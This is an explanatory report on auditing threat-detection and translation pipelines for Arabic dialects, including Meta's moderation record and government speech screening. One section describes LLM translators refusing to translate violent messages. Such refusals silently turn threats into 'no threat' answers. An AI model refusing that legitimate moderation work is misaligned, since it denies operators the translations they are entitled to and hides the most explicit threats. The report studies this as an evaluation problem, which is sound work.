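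A reasonable test set has 300 messages, made up of 100 literal threats and 40 messages of each of the five harmless types. Writing each message in MSA, Egyptian, Moroccan, Moroccan Arabizi and a mix of Moroccan and French gives 1,500 texts to classify. The 40 messages of each type should cover different situations, because changing only the name of the football team would mostly repeat the same test.

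If 2% of answers change in the less common direction, a set of this size can usually detect a gap between two versions of about 6 percentage points in false positives and about 11 points in missed threats. Within a single type of harmless message, such as curses, the gap would have to be about 23 points. A difference found only on curses therefore needs to be tested again with more curses before it counts as a finding.

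The overall false positive rate on such a test set shouldn't be reported as an estimate for live traffic, because counter-speech makes up a fifth of the harmless messages in the set but may be one in a thousand on a football forum. To estimate the live rate for each dialect, an operator can weight the false positive rate for each type of harmless message by how common that type is in a random sample of real messages in that dialect.

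## Testing systems that translate before they classify

A translate-then-classify system can make mistakes even if its classifier is perfect. If the translation turns a joke into a threat, the classifier will flag it, and a reviewer who reads only the English translation will probably agree. A test has to show which step caused the error, because better training data for the English classifier won't fix a bad translation.

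### From the sender to the reviewer

Suppose a young man in Jordan has quarrelled with a cousin who plays for a rival football team. He writes to his father:

يابا والله ما بضربه، بكرا بنذبحهم بالملعب ان شاء الله ههه

This means "Dad, I swear I won't hit him. Tomorrow we'll slaughter them on the pitch, God willing, haha." He is making a promise and a sporting boast, so the message isn't a threat.

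The system first has to recognise the dialect. The word بضربه means "I hit him" in Jordanian Arabic, where its first letter marks a verb, but "by hitting him" in Modern Standard Arabic. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs translate television dialogue from seven Arabic dialects, and linguists marked the errors. One model confused a dialect word for socks with the standard word for drinks, so it translated two pairs of women's socks as "girly" drinks.

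The translation can then go wrong in several places.

| Part of the message | Possible mistranslation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Dad" | "I'm his father" | Someone else seems to be speaking |
| "I swear" | "God willing" | A firm promise becomes a hope |
| "not" | Left out | A promise not to hit the cousin becomes a threat to hit him |
| "them" | "you" | A boast about a team becomes a threat to the reader |
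| "we'll slaughter" | "we slaughtered" | A plan becomes a report, which would hide a real threat |
| "slaughter", meaning "beat" | "butcher" | The idiom sounds literal |
| "God willing" | Translated literally | An English reader may see a religious motive in a football boast |
| "haha" | Left out | The clearest sign of humour disappears |

Magdy and colleagues found the first two mistranslations in other sentences. They also found that a model had translated a proverb meaning "you won't get lucky every time" as "and the jar doesn't stay safe every time". The proverb could be a veiled threat if it came from someone the recipient had just quarrelled with, but the English translation seems to be about a jar.

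If the translator drops the "not" from a sentence meaning "I will not hit him", the classifier receives "I will hit him" and correctly flags that text. The reviewer sees a fluent English sentence with a high score and has no reason to suspect a missing word. If the operator counts every reviewer-confirmed flag as correct, this translation error will raise the system's measured precision. The reference labels therefore have to come from people who read the original.

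### How well LLMs translate Arabic dialects

The newest evidence is encouraging. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) tested a range of models on Modern Standard Arabic and 15 national dialects, and found that most could translate them into high-quality English. Jais-2-70B, which specialises in Arabic, did best on every test set. The models had much more trouble writing in a dialect than translating from one, but a threat pipeline only has to translate from dialects.

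However, the test sentences may have been in the training data of some of the models. For translation into English, Jon and colleagues also relied on automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human one. "I will hit him" shares all four of its words with "I will not hit him", so BLEU penalises a missing "not" only slightly. Magdy and colleagues compared a version of BLEU with their linguists' scores and found a correlation of only 0.29.

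In their linguists' notes on translations into English, 13% of the errors concerned names, 9% were omissions, 7% were wrong pronouns, 6% were mishandled idioms or proverbs and 6% were additions. Another 4% were inventions with no basis in the original, and 3% changed what the speaker was doing, for example by turning a request into a command. These are shares of all errors, so they don't show how often a translated message contains each kind. The study had no category for negation, so it doesn't show how often translation drops a "not".

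Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall scores but still made 9–15% of the six models' errors in each dialect, compared with 17% if the errors were evenly split. Newer models probably make fewer errors. The two linguists who checked the English, both Egyptian, worked with a Modern Standard Arabic version of each sentence, so they may have missed some errors in Moroccan or Mauritanian Arabic.

Translation can also make a harmless text sound toxic. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared toxicity scores for non-toxic sentences before and after translation, in 207 languages. The scores rose enough to count as added toxicity in fewer than 1.5% of translations. The paper considers this negligible, but it may matter when threats are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, where the system flags 45 threats correctly, a 1.5% rate could add about 149 false flags. The test sentences were professionally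 written, so they don't show how often translation adds toxicity to slang, jokes and curses.

There is less evidence on toxicity that is lost in translation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) studied translation from Singapore's colloquial English into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Better prompts preserved more of the toxic language, but the paper warns that implied or context-dependent toxicity may still be lost. Veiled threats often rely on implication or context.

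### The 2017 and 2023 mistranslations

The Palestinian worker whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 had posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, holding a coffee and a cigarette. According to a Language Log reader, his one-word caption was short for a common blessing, "may God make them spend the morning well". The short form leaves out "God", so the verb has no stated subject. Facebook translated it into English as "hurt them", which also has no subject and is therefore an order in English.

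Police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement because the translation had changed the meaning of his blessing. Magid reports that the bulldozer made the officers more suspicious, because attackers had used such vehicles before. Police discovered the mistake while questioning him. Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) says that police confirmed only the mistaken arrest and the release, and attributes the other details to the newspaper Haaretz.

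The photograph made the bad translation harder to notice here, although context often helps readers catch such errors. Construction workers often stand beside bulldozers, but the officers treated the bulldozer as support for the words "hurt them". A reviewer who sees a false translation next to a photograph could make the same mistake.

In October 2023, Instagram's translation software added an accusation of terrorism to a user's profile. He had written that he was Palestinian, followed by a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". The English translation read "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". The BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* reports that Meta apologised and fixed the problem. The user, who wasn't Palestinian and was testing the error after a friend told him about it, said it had lasted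 at least three hours.

According to 404 Media, users found that the Arabic phrase alone translated correctly and that adding "Palestinian" triggered the error. Two researchers suggested that the software had learned from internet text to associate the words. Meta had not explained the cause six days later, so their explanation remains a guess.

The users had in effect run a small matched-content test. An operator can run a larger one by putting different nationalities, religions and place names into the same harmless messages and counting how often violent words appear in the translations.

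### Translation or direct classification

*Translate, then Detect*, a study led by researchers at Meta, is the broadest comparison of the two approaches. It tested 27 pipelines in 17 languages, using ten datasets of toxic or hateful text. The pipelines used five systems to translate the text into English, and the classifiers included encoders and an LLM judge. None of the datasets measures threats specifically.

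The study compared translation with two kinds of direct classifier. One kind had learned from examples in the same dataset that the researchers used for testing. The other had learned from different data, which is the usual situation for an operator who downloads a ready-made classifier. For each language, the researchers compared the best pipeline of each kind by AUC. Some of the results were:

| Language | Direct, trained on similar data | Direct, trained on other data | Translated into English |
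|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Hebrew | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Malayalam | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |

Translating before classifying beat the classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. It also beat the specially trained classifiers in three of seven languages (German, Turkish and Amharic), though by only 0.01 in German and 0.02 in Turkish.

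Four of translation's 13 wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean little because both pipelines had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the Malayalam scores, for example, would make direct classification the winner, with 0.62 against 0.55 for translation. These four languages and Hindi, which also scored below 0.5, share one dataset, so there may be a problem with its labels. Without that dataset, translation won in nine of 11 languages, tied in Hebrew and lost in Levantine Arabic.

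The comparison also gave translation an advantage, because the researchers could choose from up to 20 combinations of translator and English classifier but had only two direct classifiers for Arabic. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the extra choice doesn't explain most of its success.

Direct classification probably outperformed translation in Arabic because the better of the two classifiers had been trained on Arabic examples from another dataset. The test set was L-HSAB, the collection of Syrian and Lebanese tweets, so the result doesn't cover Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. The Hebrew test had only 500 texts, and neither approach was useful, with an AUC of 0.44.

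An operator can't use these figures to predict how many errors to expect in one dialect. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless messages, and bad translations move 30 of them from below every threat in the ranking to above every threat. The AUC falls by 0.03, the same as the gap in Levantine Arabic. If all 30 come from a dialect with only 100 harmless messages in the test, any threshold low enough to catch a single threat will give that dialect a false positive rate of at least 30%.

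Translation helped most in languages with a lot of text on the web and good translation systems. According to the paper, translation could therefore widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages, even while it improves average performance.

The study also tested Llama 3.1 8B as an LLM judge. In six of the seven languages with the least web text, the judge was more accurate on English translations than on the originals. An English encoder given translations also beat the judge in six of the seven. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current LLM judges, which are much better at reading languages other than English.

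### When the translator refuses

An LLM with safety training may refuse to translate a violent message. The English classifier then receives a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and labels it non-threatening. If the translator refuses 5% of threats and the classifier misses 10% of the rest, the system misses 14.5% of threats. The refused messages may well include the most explicit threats.

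Whether a model refuses to translate a message can depend on the target language as well as the content. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12%, all involving sensitive topics such as killing or explosives. A sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish, but requesting a Czech translation triggered the content filter. Both models are old, but the finding is a reason to test each language pair for refusals.

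*Translate, then Detect* counted refusals with a second model, which flagged any output it rated at least 95% likely to be a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's measured refusal rate was highest in Thai and below 1% in Arabic. People then checked a sample of the flagged outputs in five languages. All the outputs they checked in Thai and German were real refusals, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic.

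The paper calls these figures true positive rates, but they measure precision. It also describes the detector's accuracy in Arabic as high, although most of the Arabic flags were wrong. The Arabic sample was probably about ten outputs, the minimum for each dataset. If four of the ten were real refusals, the true share could be from 17% to 69%. The check covered only flagged outputs, so it doesn't show how many refusals the detector missed.

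The researchers also trained Llama further on translation. Measured refusals fell in every language, and the retrained model translated every message in the human check. AUC improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more text on the web. This training seems worthwhile for Arabic, though the sample is too small to establish that it removes every refusal.

Conventional translation software is another option. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a project that used a safety classifier to find unsafe training examples and sent them to Google's translation service, which usually translates such text without refusing. A threat pipeline that translates before it classifies can't sort messages this way, but it can send a message to conventional software whenever the LLM refuses to translate it, and to a person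 who reads the dialect if both fail. An audit should count refusals separately for each dialect and should not record them as "no threat" answers.

### Finding which step caused the error

An auditor can separate translation errors from classification errors by giving the same English classifier two translations of each message. Native speakers first label the originals. They might, for example, judge 400 Moroccan messages harmless. A professional translator and the system's own translator then each translate the messages into English, and the auditor runs both versions through the classifier at the same threshold.

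| Professional translation | Machine translation | Messages | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 330 | No error |
| Passed | Flagged | 38 | Machine translation |
| Flagged | Flagged | 22 | Classifier |
| Flagged | Passed | 10 | Classifier, with the machine translation hiding its mistake |

The false positive rate is 15% with machine translation (60 of 400) and 8% with professional translation (32 of 400). Machine translation therefore adds 7 percentage points, and the other 8 would remain even if the machine translated as well as the professional. Of the messages on which the answers differ, 38 were wrongly flagged only with machine translation and 10 only with professional translation. McNemar's test on these counts gives a statistic of 16.3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

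Repeating the test in another dialect shows where the gap between the two comes from.

| False positive rate | Egyptian | Moroccan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With professional translation | 7% | 8% | 1 point |
| Added by machine translation | 2 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| With machine translation | 9% | 15% | 6 points |

Here five of the six points come from translation, so the operator should improve the Moroccan translations before retraining the classifier. The auditor also needs to repeat the test on real threats, because a translator that softens everything would lower the false positive rate but make the classifier miss real threats.

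As in a matched-content test, the professional translator needs to know the context, but good translators can still choose different words. For the football boast, one might write "we'll slaughter them" and another "we'll thrash them", and the classifier might flag only the first. Having two people each translate the same sample of messages shows how much the result depends on such choices.

The 22 messages that the classifier flagged in both versions need another check. English speakers who haven't seen the originals should label the professional translations. If they also see a threat, even a careful translation lost the harmless meaning. Otherwise, the classifier made the error.

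Bilingual speakers can take the 38 messages that were misclassified only when machine-translated, correct one translation mistake at a time, and rerun the classifier after each correction. If restoring a missing "not" removes the flag, the missing negation caused the misclassification. An operator would probably learn more from fifty such corrections than from another BLEU score.

Reviewers can be tested in a similar way. One group sees only the machine translation, while a second group of reviewers who know the dialect also sees the original. If the first group confirms many more false flags than the second, human review in English is not correcting the system's translation errors.

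### When translation is worth using

Translation makes the most sense when an operator has no good classifier for a dialect and too few labelled messages to train one. The Ukrainian and Portuguese results show how large the benefit can be. Translation also lets the operator maintain one classifier instead of ten, and gives reviewers who don't know the dialect something to read. A bilingual speaker can inspect a bad translation, whereas it is often hard to see why an LLM judge gave a wrong answer.

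Translating first loses some meaning, probably most in idioms, unusual spellings and mixed text. Dan and colleagues advise treating translation as a design choice rather than a neutral first step. An operator whose LLM translates Moroccan well could also ask it to judge the Moroccan text directly, which would avoid the loss.

For the major Arabic dialects, direct classification is probably the better starting point, given the Levantine result and how well current models read Arabic. But the operator should test both approaches on the same labelled messages in each dialect, since the one that works better in Levantine may not work better in Moroccan. If the operator can run both in deployment, it can send messages on which they disagree to someone who reads the dialect. Agreement is less informative, because both approaches may miss the same threat, such as one made through a proverb about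 a jar.

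## Auditing a system already in use

A platform's threat classifier makes thousands of decisions a day, but people mostly check the posts it flagged. The platform's ordinary records are therefore a poor guide to the classifier's error rates.

### What the records leave out

Suppose someone writes "remember what happened to your cousin" in Moroccan Arabic and the classifier scores it at 0.1. No moderator sees the message, and unless the recipient reports it, nobody learns that the system missed a threat. WYSU (2025) reported that Meta also uses LLMs to screen some posts that it is "highly confident" break no rules, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. This is a sensible use of their time, but it makes any threats among the screened posts harder to find.

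User reports reveal only some of the threats that a classifier misses. In three cases that later reached the Oversight Board, users appealed to Meta to take posts down, and Meta closed the appeals without human review because of an automated tool. If such a tool misclassifies the same phrases as the classifier, it will dismiss complaints about the threats that the classifier missed.

The number of misses can be very large. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reports that a data scientist who left Facebook in December 2020 estimated that the company removed less than 5% of the hate speech on its platform. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* discusses internal estimates, including one of only 0.6% for violence and incitement. These estimates are too old to describe current systems, but they show how much a count of removals can leave out.

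Removal rates have another problem, which is that they depend on how common threats are as well as on the system's errors. If p is the share of posts that are threats, then:

removal rate = p(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Suppose a system misses 20% of threats and wrongly removes 0.1% of harmless posts in each of two dialects. If threats make up 0.5% of posts in one dialect and 2% in the other, the system will remove 0.5% of posts in the first and 1.7% in the second. The second dialect has more than three times the removal rate but the same error rates. Removal rates also depend on the platform's rules. A ban on praising a listed organisation will lead to more removals where that organisation runs the government, even if nobody makes a mistake.

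The error rate among appealed removals can differ from the rate among all removals, because people choose whether to appeal. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, reported that Facebook had found errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that were appealed, but the share among all Arabic takedowns could be lower. Suppose 200 of 1,000 removals are mistakes, and that 40% of the people with a wrongly removed post appeal, compared with 10% of the others. There would be 80 appeals against mistakes and 80 against correct removals, so half of the appeals would succeed although only a fifth of the removals were wrong. WIRED gives a similar figure for appeals by owners of disabled advertising accounts, so the "nearly half" may not describe ordinary posts.

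Advocacy groups' collections have the same limitation. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries and acknowledged that the cases were not necessarily representative. Such cases can show what kinds of mistakes a platform makes, but not how often.

### Sampling posts that the system passed

To estimate misses, an auditor has to look at posts that the system didn't flag. A purely random sample would contain very few threats, so it is more efficient to group all the posts by score and sample some groups more heavily. Native speakers then label the sampled posts without seeing what the system decided.

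In this invented example, the system scored a million Moroccan Arabic posts in a week and flagged those at 0.70 or above. Each sampled post represents a known number of posts in its group, and that number is its weight.

| Group | Posts | Sampled | Weight | Threats in sample | Estimated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Passed, score 0.20 or above | 40,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
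| Passed, score below 0.20 | 950,000 | 1,900 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

There were an estimated 4,700 threats in total, and the system missed 1,700 of them, a false negative rate of 36%. The other 350 flagged posts in the sample represent 7,000 false alarms among about 995,000 non-threats, a false positive rate of 0.7%.

An auditor who left out the sampling weights would get both error rates badly wrong. The sample contains 181 threats, and the system missed 31 of them, an unweighted false negative rate of 17%. It also contains 3,219 non-threats, and the system flagged 350 of them, an unweighted false positive rate of 11%.

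The estimate's main weakness is that it counts the single threat found among the 1,900 posts sampled from the lowest group as 500 threats. The true number in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 2,800, and this uncertainty alone means that the false negative rate could be from 29% to 57%. Even if the sample had contained no threats, there could still have been up to about 1,500 in the group.

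Labelling more low-scoring posts would help, but dividing that group further takes less labelling. The auditor could sample more heavily from posts that contain a violent word, that a different model flags or that a user reported. The other posts still need some chance of selection, including any that an LLM screened out earlier and any that moderators have since removed. Otherwise the estimate will leave them out, and the result won't show the omission.

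Each dialect needs its own sample. If a native reader decides that a post sampled as Moroccan is really Algerian, the post should count toward the Algerian results but keep its original sampling weight.

The auditor should also record what caused each removal, because the classifier is only one part of a live system. Meta, for example, keeps banks of banned images, videos and phrases and automatically removes posts that match them. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reported that staff had added some images by mistake after October 2023 and, according to the documents, had no process for taking them out. Meta replied that removing an item was relatively easy. One wrong entry can remove thousands of copies of the same picture, and retraining the classifier would not restore them.

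### The claim that 77% of Arabic terrorism flags were wrong

The widely repeated claim that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time seems to come from an audit of flagged posts. The figure first appeared on 25 October 2021, when several news organisations published stories based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. WIRED traced it to an internal document from December 2020. A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

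The Associated Press story that MPR News published the same day attributed the 77% to human moderators and described it differently, as the share of inoffensive Arabic posts that they flagged as terrorist content. If that means all inoffensive posts, it can't be right, because Facebook would have flagged most of what its Arabic users wrote.

More plausibly, 77% of the flags were wrong, which is a precision of 23%. The false positive rate could still have been low. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 posts supported terrorism and the system caught 80 of them. With a precision of 23%, it would also have flagged about 268 of the 99,900 harmless posts, or 0.27%.

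The claim therefore traces back only to a figure that the company disputes. The two stories differ on whether people or software made the mistakes, and neither gives the number of posts checked or explains how Facebook chose them. The figure also concerns terrorist content, and it can't show a disparity without the same figure for other languages.

### What BSR measured in Meta's data

The most detailed public review of how a live system handles Arabic began after Facebook's reviewers wrongly removed an Egyptian user's post sharing an Al Jazeera report on threats of violence by the military wing of Hamas. The Oversight Board then recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, which examined Meta's conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021 and published its findings in September 2022.

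BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, examined individual cases, and analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew posts from Israel and Palestine. This gave it evidence that outside researchers rarely see. But it published no error rates, because the data did not meet its standards for detailed disclosure. It also had no "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed. Meta had estimated how common violating posts were in the whole Arabic market, but not in Israel or Palestine.

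The main findings rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| More wrongful removals and penalties per user in Arabic than in Hebrew | Meta's internal data |
| More proactive detection of possible violations in Arabic | Meta's internal data |
| More missed violations in Hebrew | Internal materials and interviews |
| Lower classifier accuracy on Palestinian Arabic | Inference, because the dialect is less common and reviewers' mistakes probably entered the training data |
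| Posts sent to reviewers who didn't know the dialect | A possible cause that BSR asked Meta to investigate |

The first finding is good evidence that Arabic speakers bore more of the mistakes, but it isn't a false positive rate because BSR adjusted for the number of users, not the number of harmless posts. If Arabic speakers posted twice as often about the fighting, they would have had about twice as many wrongful removals per user even if the false positive rate were the same in both languages. BSR also doesn't explain how Meta identified the mistakes, and a count based on successful appeals would omit everyone who didn't appeal. BSR notes that those users kept the penalties from wrongful removals, which could make their later posts less visible.

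The finding about Hebrew is less certain because Meta had no specific measure of missed violations, but the explanation for it is convincing. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. Cases then rose as much as tenfold on peak days.

The lack of a Hebrew classifier probably contributed to both gaps. Without one, Meta would miss more hostile Hebrew posts, but it also couldn't wrongly flag harmless ones automatically. Part of the difference in wrongful removals may come from having a classifier only for Arabic, rather than from that classifier's poor accuracy on Palestinian Arabic. Testing the Arabic classifier on posts in Palestinian and other dialects would have distinguished between the two explanations.

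Some mistakes came from people rather than classifiers. A contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, a militant group. The block hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem from search results.

BSR found unintentional bias at Meta but no intentional bias, either in the company as a whole or among individual employees. Policies and practices that looked neutral affected some groups more than others. One cause was Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which draws on US terrorist designations that focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and groups. Palestinians were also more likely to break the policy because Hamas governed Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising what Hamas did as a government.

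An error rate would not reveal that last problem, just as it would not reveal the problem with the old rule on *shaheed*. BSR examined enforcement of the *Violence and incitement* policy, which covers threats, but gave no separate results for threats.

### The claim about lower thresholds in October 2023

The second widely repeated claim is that Meta lowered its confidence thresholds for Palestinian content after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 21 October. In *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, Schechner, Horwitz and colleagues (2023) described managers tightening Instagram's filters against a surge of hateful comments, then tightening them again only in the Palestinian territories.

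A letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren sent to Meta in December 2023 repeats the newspaper's figures. Meta's system normally had to be 80% certain that a comment broke the rules before Meta hid it. Meta cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta said that more comments there broke the rules and that it needed the lower threshold to match the results elsewhere.

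Meta confirmed part of this to the Oversight Board. The Board's decision *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports that the company lowered the thresholds for its hate speech, bullying, and violence and incitement classifiers. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, and Meta had not reversed it by 11 December. A second Board decision reports that Meta also lowered the threshold for its graphic violence classifier.

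It is therefore well established that Meta lowered thresholds in the region, including for the classifier most relevant to threats. The evidence for the separate 25% threshold is the newspaper's reporting, although Meta explained the lower threshold in its reply and didn't deny it. The claim is often worded too loosely, because the reported rule depended on where a comment came from, not on whether it was in Arabic or supported Palestinians.

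Meta hid comments scoring from 25% to 40% in the Palestinian territories but left them visible in neighbouring countries. If the scores were accurate probabilities, between 60% and 75% of those comments broke no rules. If BSR was right that the classifiers were less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, Meta was also hiding comments at lower scores in the place where the scores were less reliable.

An audit that combined all posts from October 2023 would mix decisions made under two or three thresholds. The auditor needs to know which threshold applied to each post, and should calculate error rates separately for each period and place.

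### Dialect routing and Meta's final update

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) committed to ten of them and to parts of four more, agreed to study six and declined one. It said its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. Meta had already launched a Hebrew classifier, but according to an article summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it did not use this classifier on Instagram comments soon after 7 October 2023 because it had too little data.

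In its final update, in December 2025, Meta counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, up from ten in Meta (2024). Only two of the six additions were new work. Meta had finished the other four by September 2022 and had previously listed them under "no further updates". Meta's definition of "complete" also includes commitments to carry out only part of a recommendation. Of the remaining five recommendations, one was still in progress and Meta planned no further action on four.

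The most relevant change for Arabic is dialect routing, launched in November 2024, which sends posts first to moderators likely to understand the dialect. This should help, since native speakers of a dialect often catch meanings that other Arabic speakers miss. But routing can't help with threats that never reach a reviewer or posts that software removes on its own.

BSR had also asked Meta to consider a classifier specific to Arabic dialects. In 2022, Meta described one that would identify a post's dialect to help with routing. Identifying the dialect accurately would not necessarily improve judgments of whether a Palestinian post is a threat.

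Meta wrote that it expected routing to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the launch, and none appear to be public. Comparing the two periods would be difficult even with those rates, because the war changed what people posted. Meta could instead have sent a random half of the posts in each dialect through the old system for a few weeks and had native experts check decisions from both halves without knowing which system had made them.

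Meta also decided not to track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities. BSR had recommended tracking it because Meta couldn't tell whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021. Without labels showing which group a post attacks, Meta can't easily calculate whether its systems miss more threats against one group than against another.

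In 2022 BSR also recommended a systematic way to measure both wrongful removals and missed violations in a crisis. Meta replied that it monitored removals and appeals, neither of which shows how many violations it missed. It also had a quality programme in which human experts graded moderation decisions. According to The Guardian, this programme covered Arabic, but scoring was declared "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions. Meta said it measured Hebrew accuracy in other ways, including with Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Unless Meta measures accuracy the same way in both languages, even its own staff can't reliably compare the error rates.

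7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital rights group, welcomed Meta's Hebrew classifier and the changes to its policy on dangerous organisations, but urged Meta to carry out all the recommendations immediately. A year later, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* argued that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine while inflammatory speech in Hebrew spread freely. Both groups responded before dialect routing began, so their criticism isn't evidence about whether it worked.

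### LLMs in place of reviewers

Meta's move to LLMs may have made dialect routing less important, because a Palestinian moderator's knowledge of the dialect can't help with a post that only an LLM reviews. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on outside moderators and had begun testing tools built on LLMs. Meta said that people would still review content, according to RTÉ. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

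In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's new moderation systems often removed posts they shouldn't and had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) also quotes Meta's reply that, in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more violations.

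Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose human reviewers make 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, including 500 in the 5,000 decisions about posts in Arabic dialects. An LLM that made 1,000 mistakes on those posts and 7,700 on the rest would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on the posts in Arabic dialects.

The Jerusalem Post article *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* reports that the Oversight Board has asked for public comments on the use of LLMs in moderation. Publishing both error rates for each major dialect would answer the employees' complaint more directly than publishing an average would. Meta could estimate these rates by having native speakers label a weighted sample of posts from each dialect.

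## Deciding whether the results justify consequential use

Immigration officials, police forces and AI companies, like social media platforms, use software to look for danger in what people write. When they do, a mistaken flag can contribute to a refused visa or an arrest. A false positive rate that is tolerable for choosing which posts to read first may be far too high for those decisions, so an evaluation has to start from what the flag will lead to.

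### Who uses automated readings of speech

The US State Department reviews the online accounts of more and more visa applicants. Its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) added foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals from 1 October, on top of students, exchange visitors and several kinds of temporary worker. The announcement does not mention AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that a separate programme, "Catch and Revoke", would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. That programme looks for apparent support for Hamas and other listed groups, which is different from making a threat. According to JNS's *US State Department to vet social media of student visa applicants*, officials have been reluctant to explain how they might use AI on applicants' posts. Nothing public shows whether any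 AI used is an LLM.

A consular officer still makes the visa decision. According to a State Department cable described in Boston University's *DOS Resumes Scheduling Visa Interviews*, worrying online content should lead to further review, not automatic refusal. The law firm Fennemore's *The New Reality of Consular Visa Processing* (2026) found no public evidence that AI alone approves or denies visas, but notes that software may flag, translate or summarise information before the officer sees it.

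US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles applications for residence and citizenship, said in its *30-Day Public Comment Response Matrix* (2025) that it "does not use artificial intelligence for social media vetting". Two weeks later it announced a vetting centre that would use AI, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new vetting center* (2025). Both statements can be true if the centre uses AI only on material other than social media posts.

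The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, publishes a list of its AI systems. One entry, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, describes a tool that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to find travellers' accounts and look for security risks. The tool detects and translates text, but the entry doesn't name an LLM, list the languages or give error rates. According to the entry, the vendor trained the tool on many "language types and vernaculars", but that doesn't show how well it handles any of them. Immigration Impact describes a similar CBP tool called Babel.

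According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a commercial LLM on its tip line to write an English summary of each tip, whatever language the tip is in, and to suggest a case category. The person accused usually didn't write the tip, so the model may be summarising someone else's account of what they said. If someone reports that a neighbour said "we'll slaughter you" but leaves out that they were talking about football, no classifier can tell from the tip that the neighbour was joking.

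Less is public about monitoring by police and armed forces. *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025) reports a $5.7 million ICE contract for software from Zignal Labs that the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use. In March 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance unit had trained an LLM on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had started using it.

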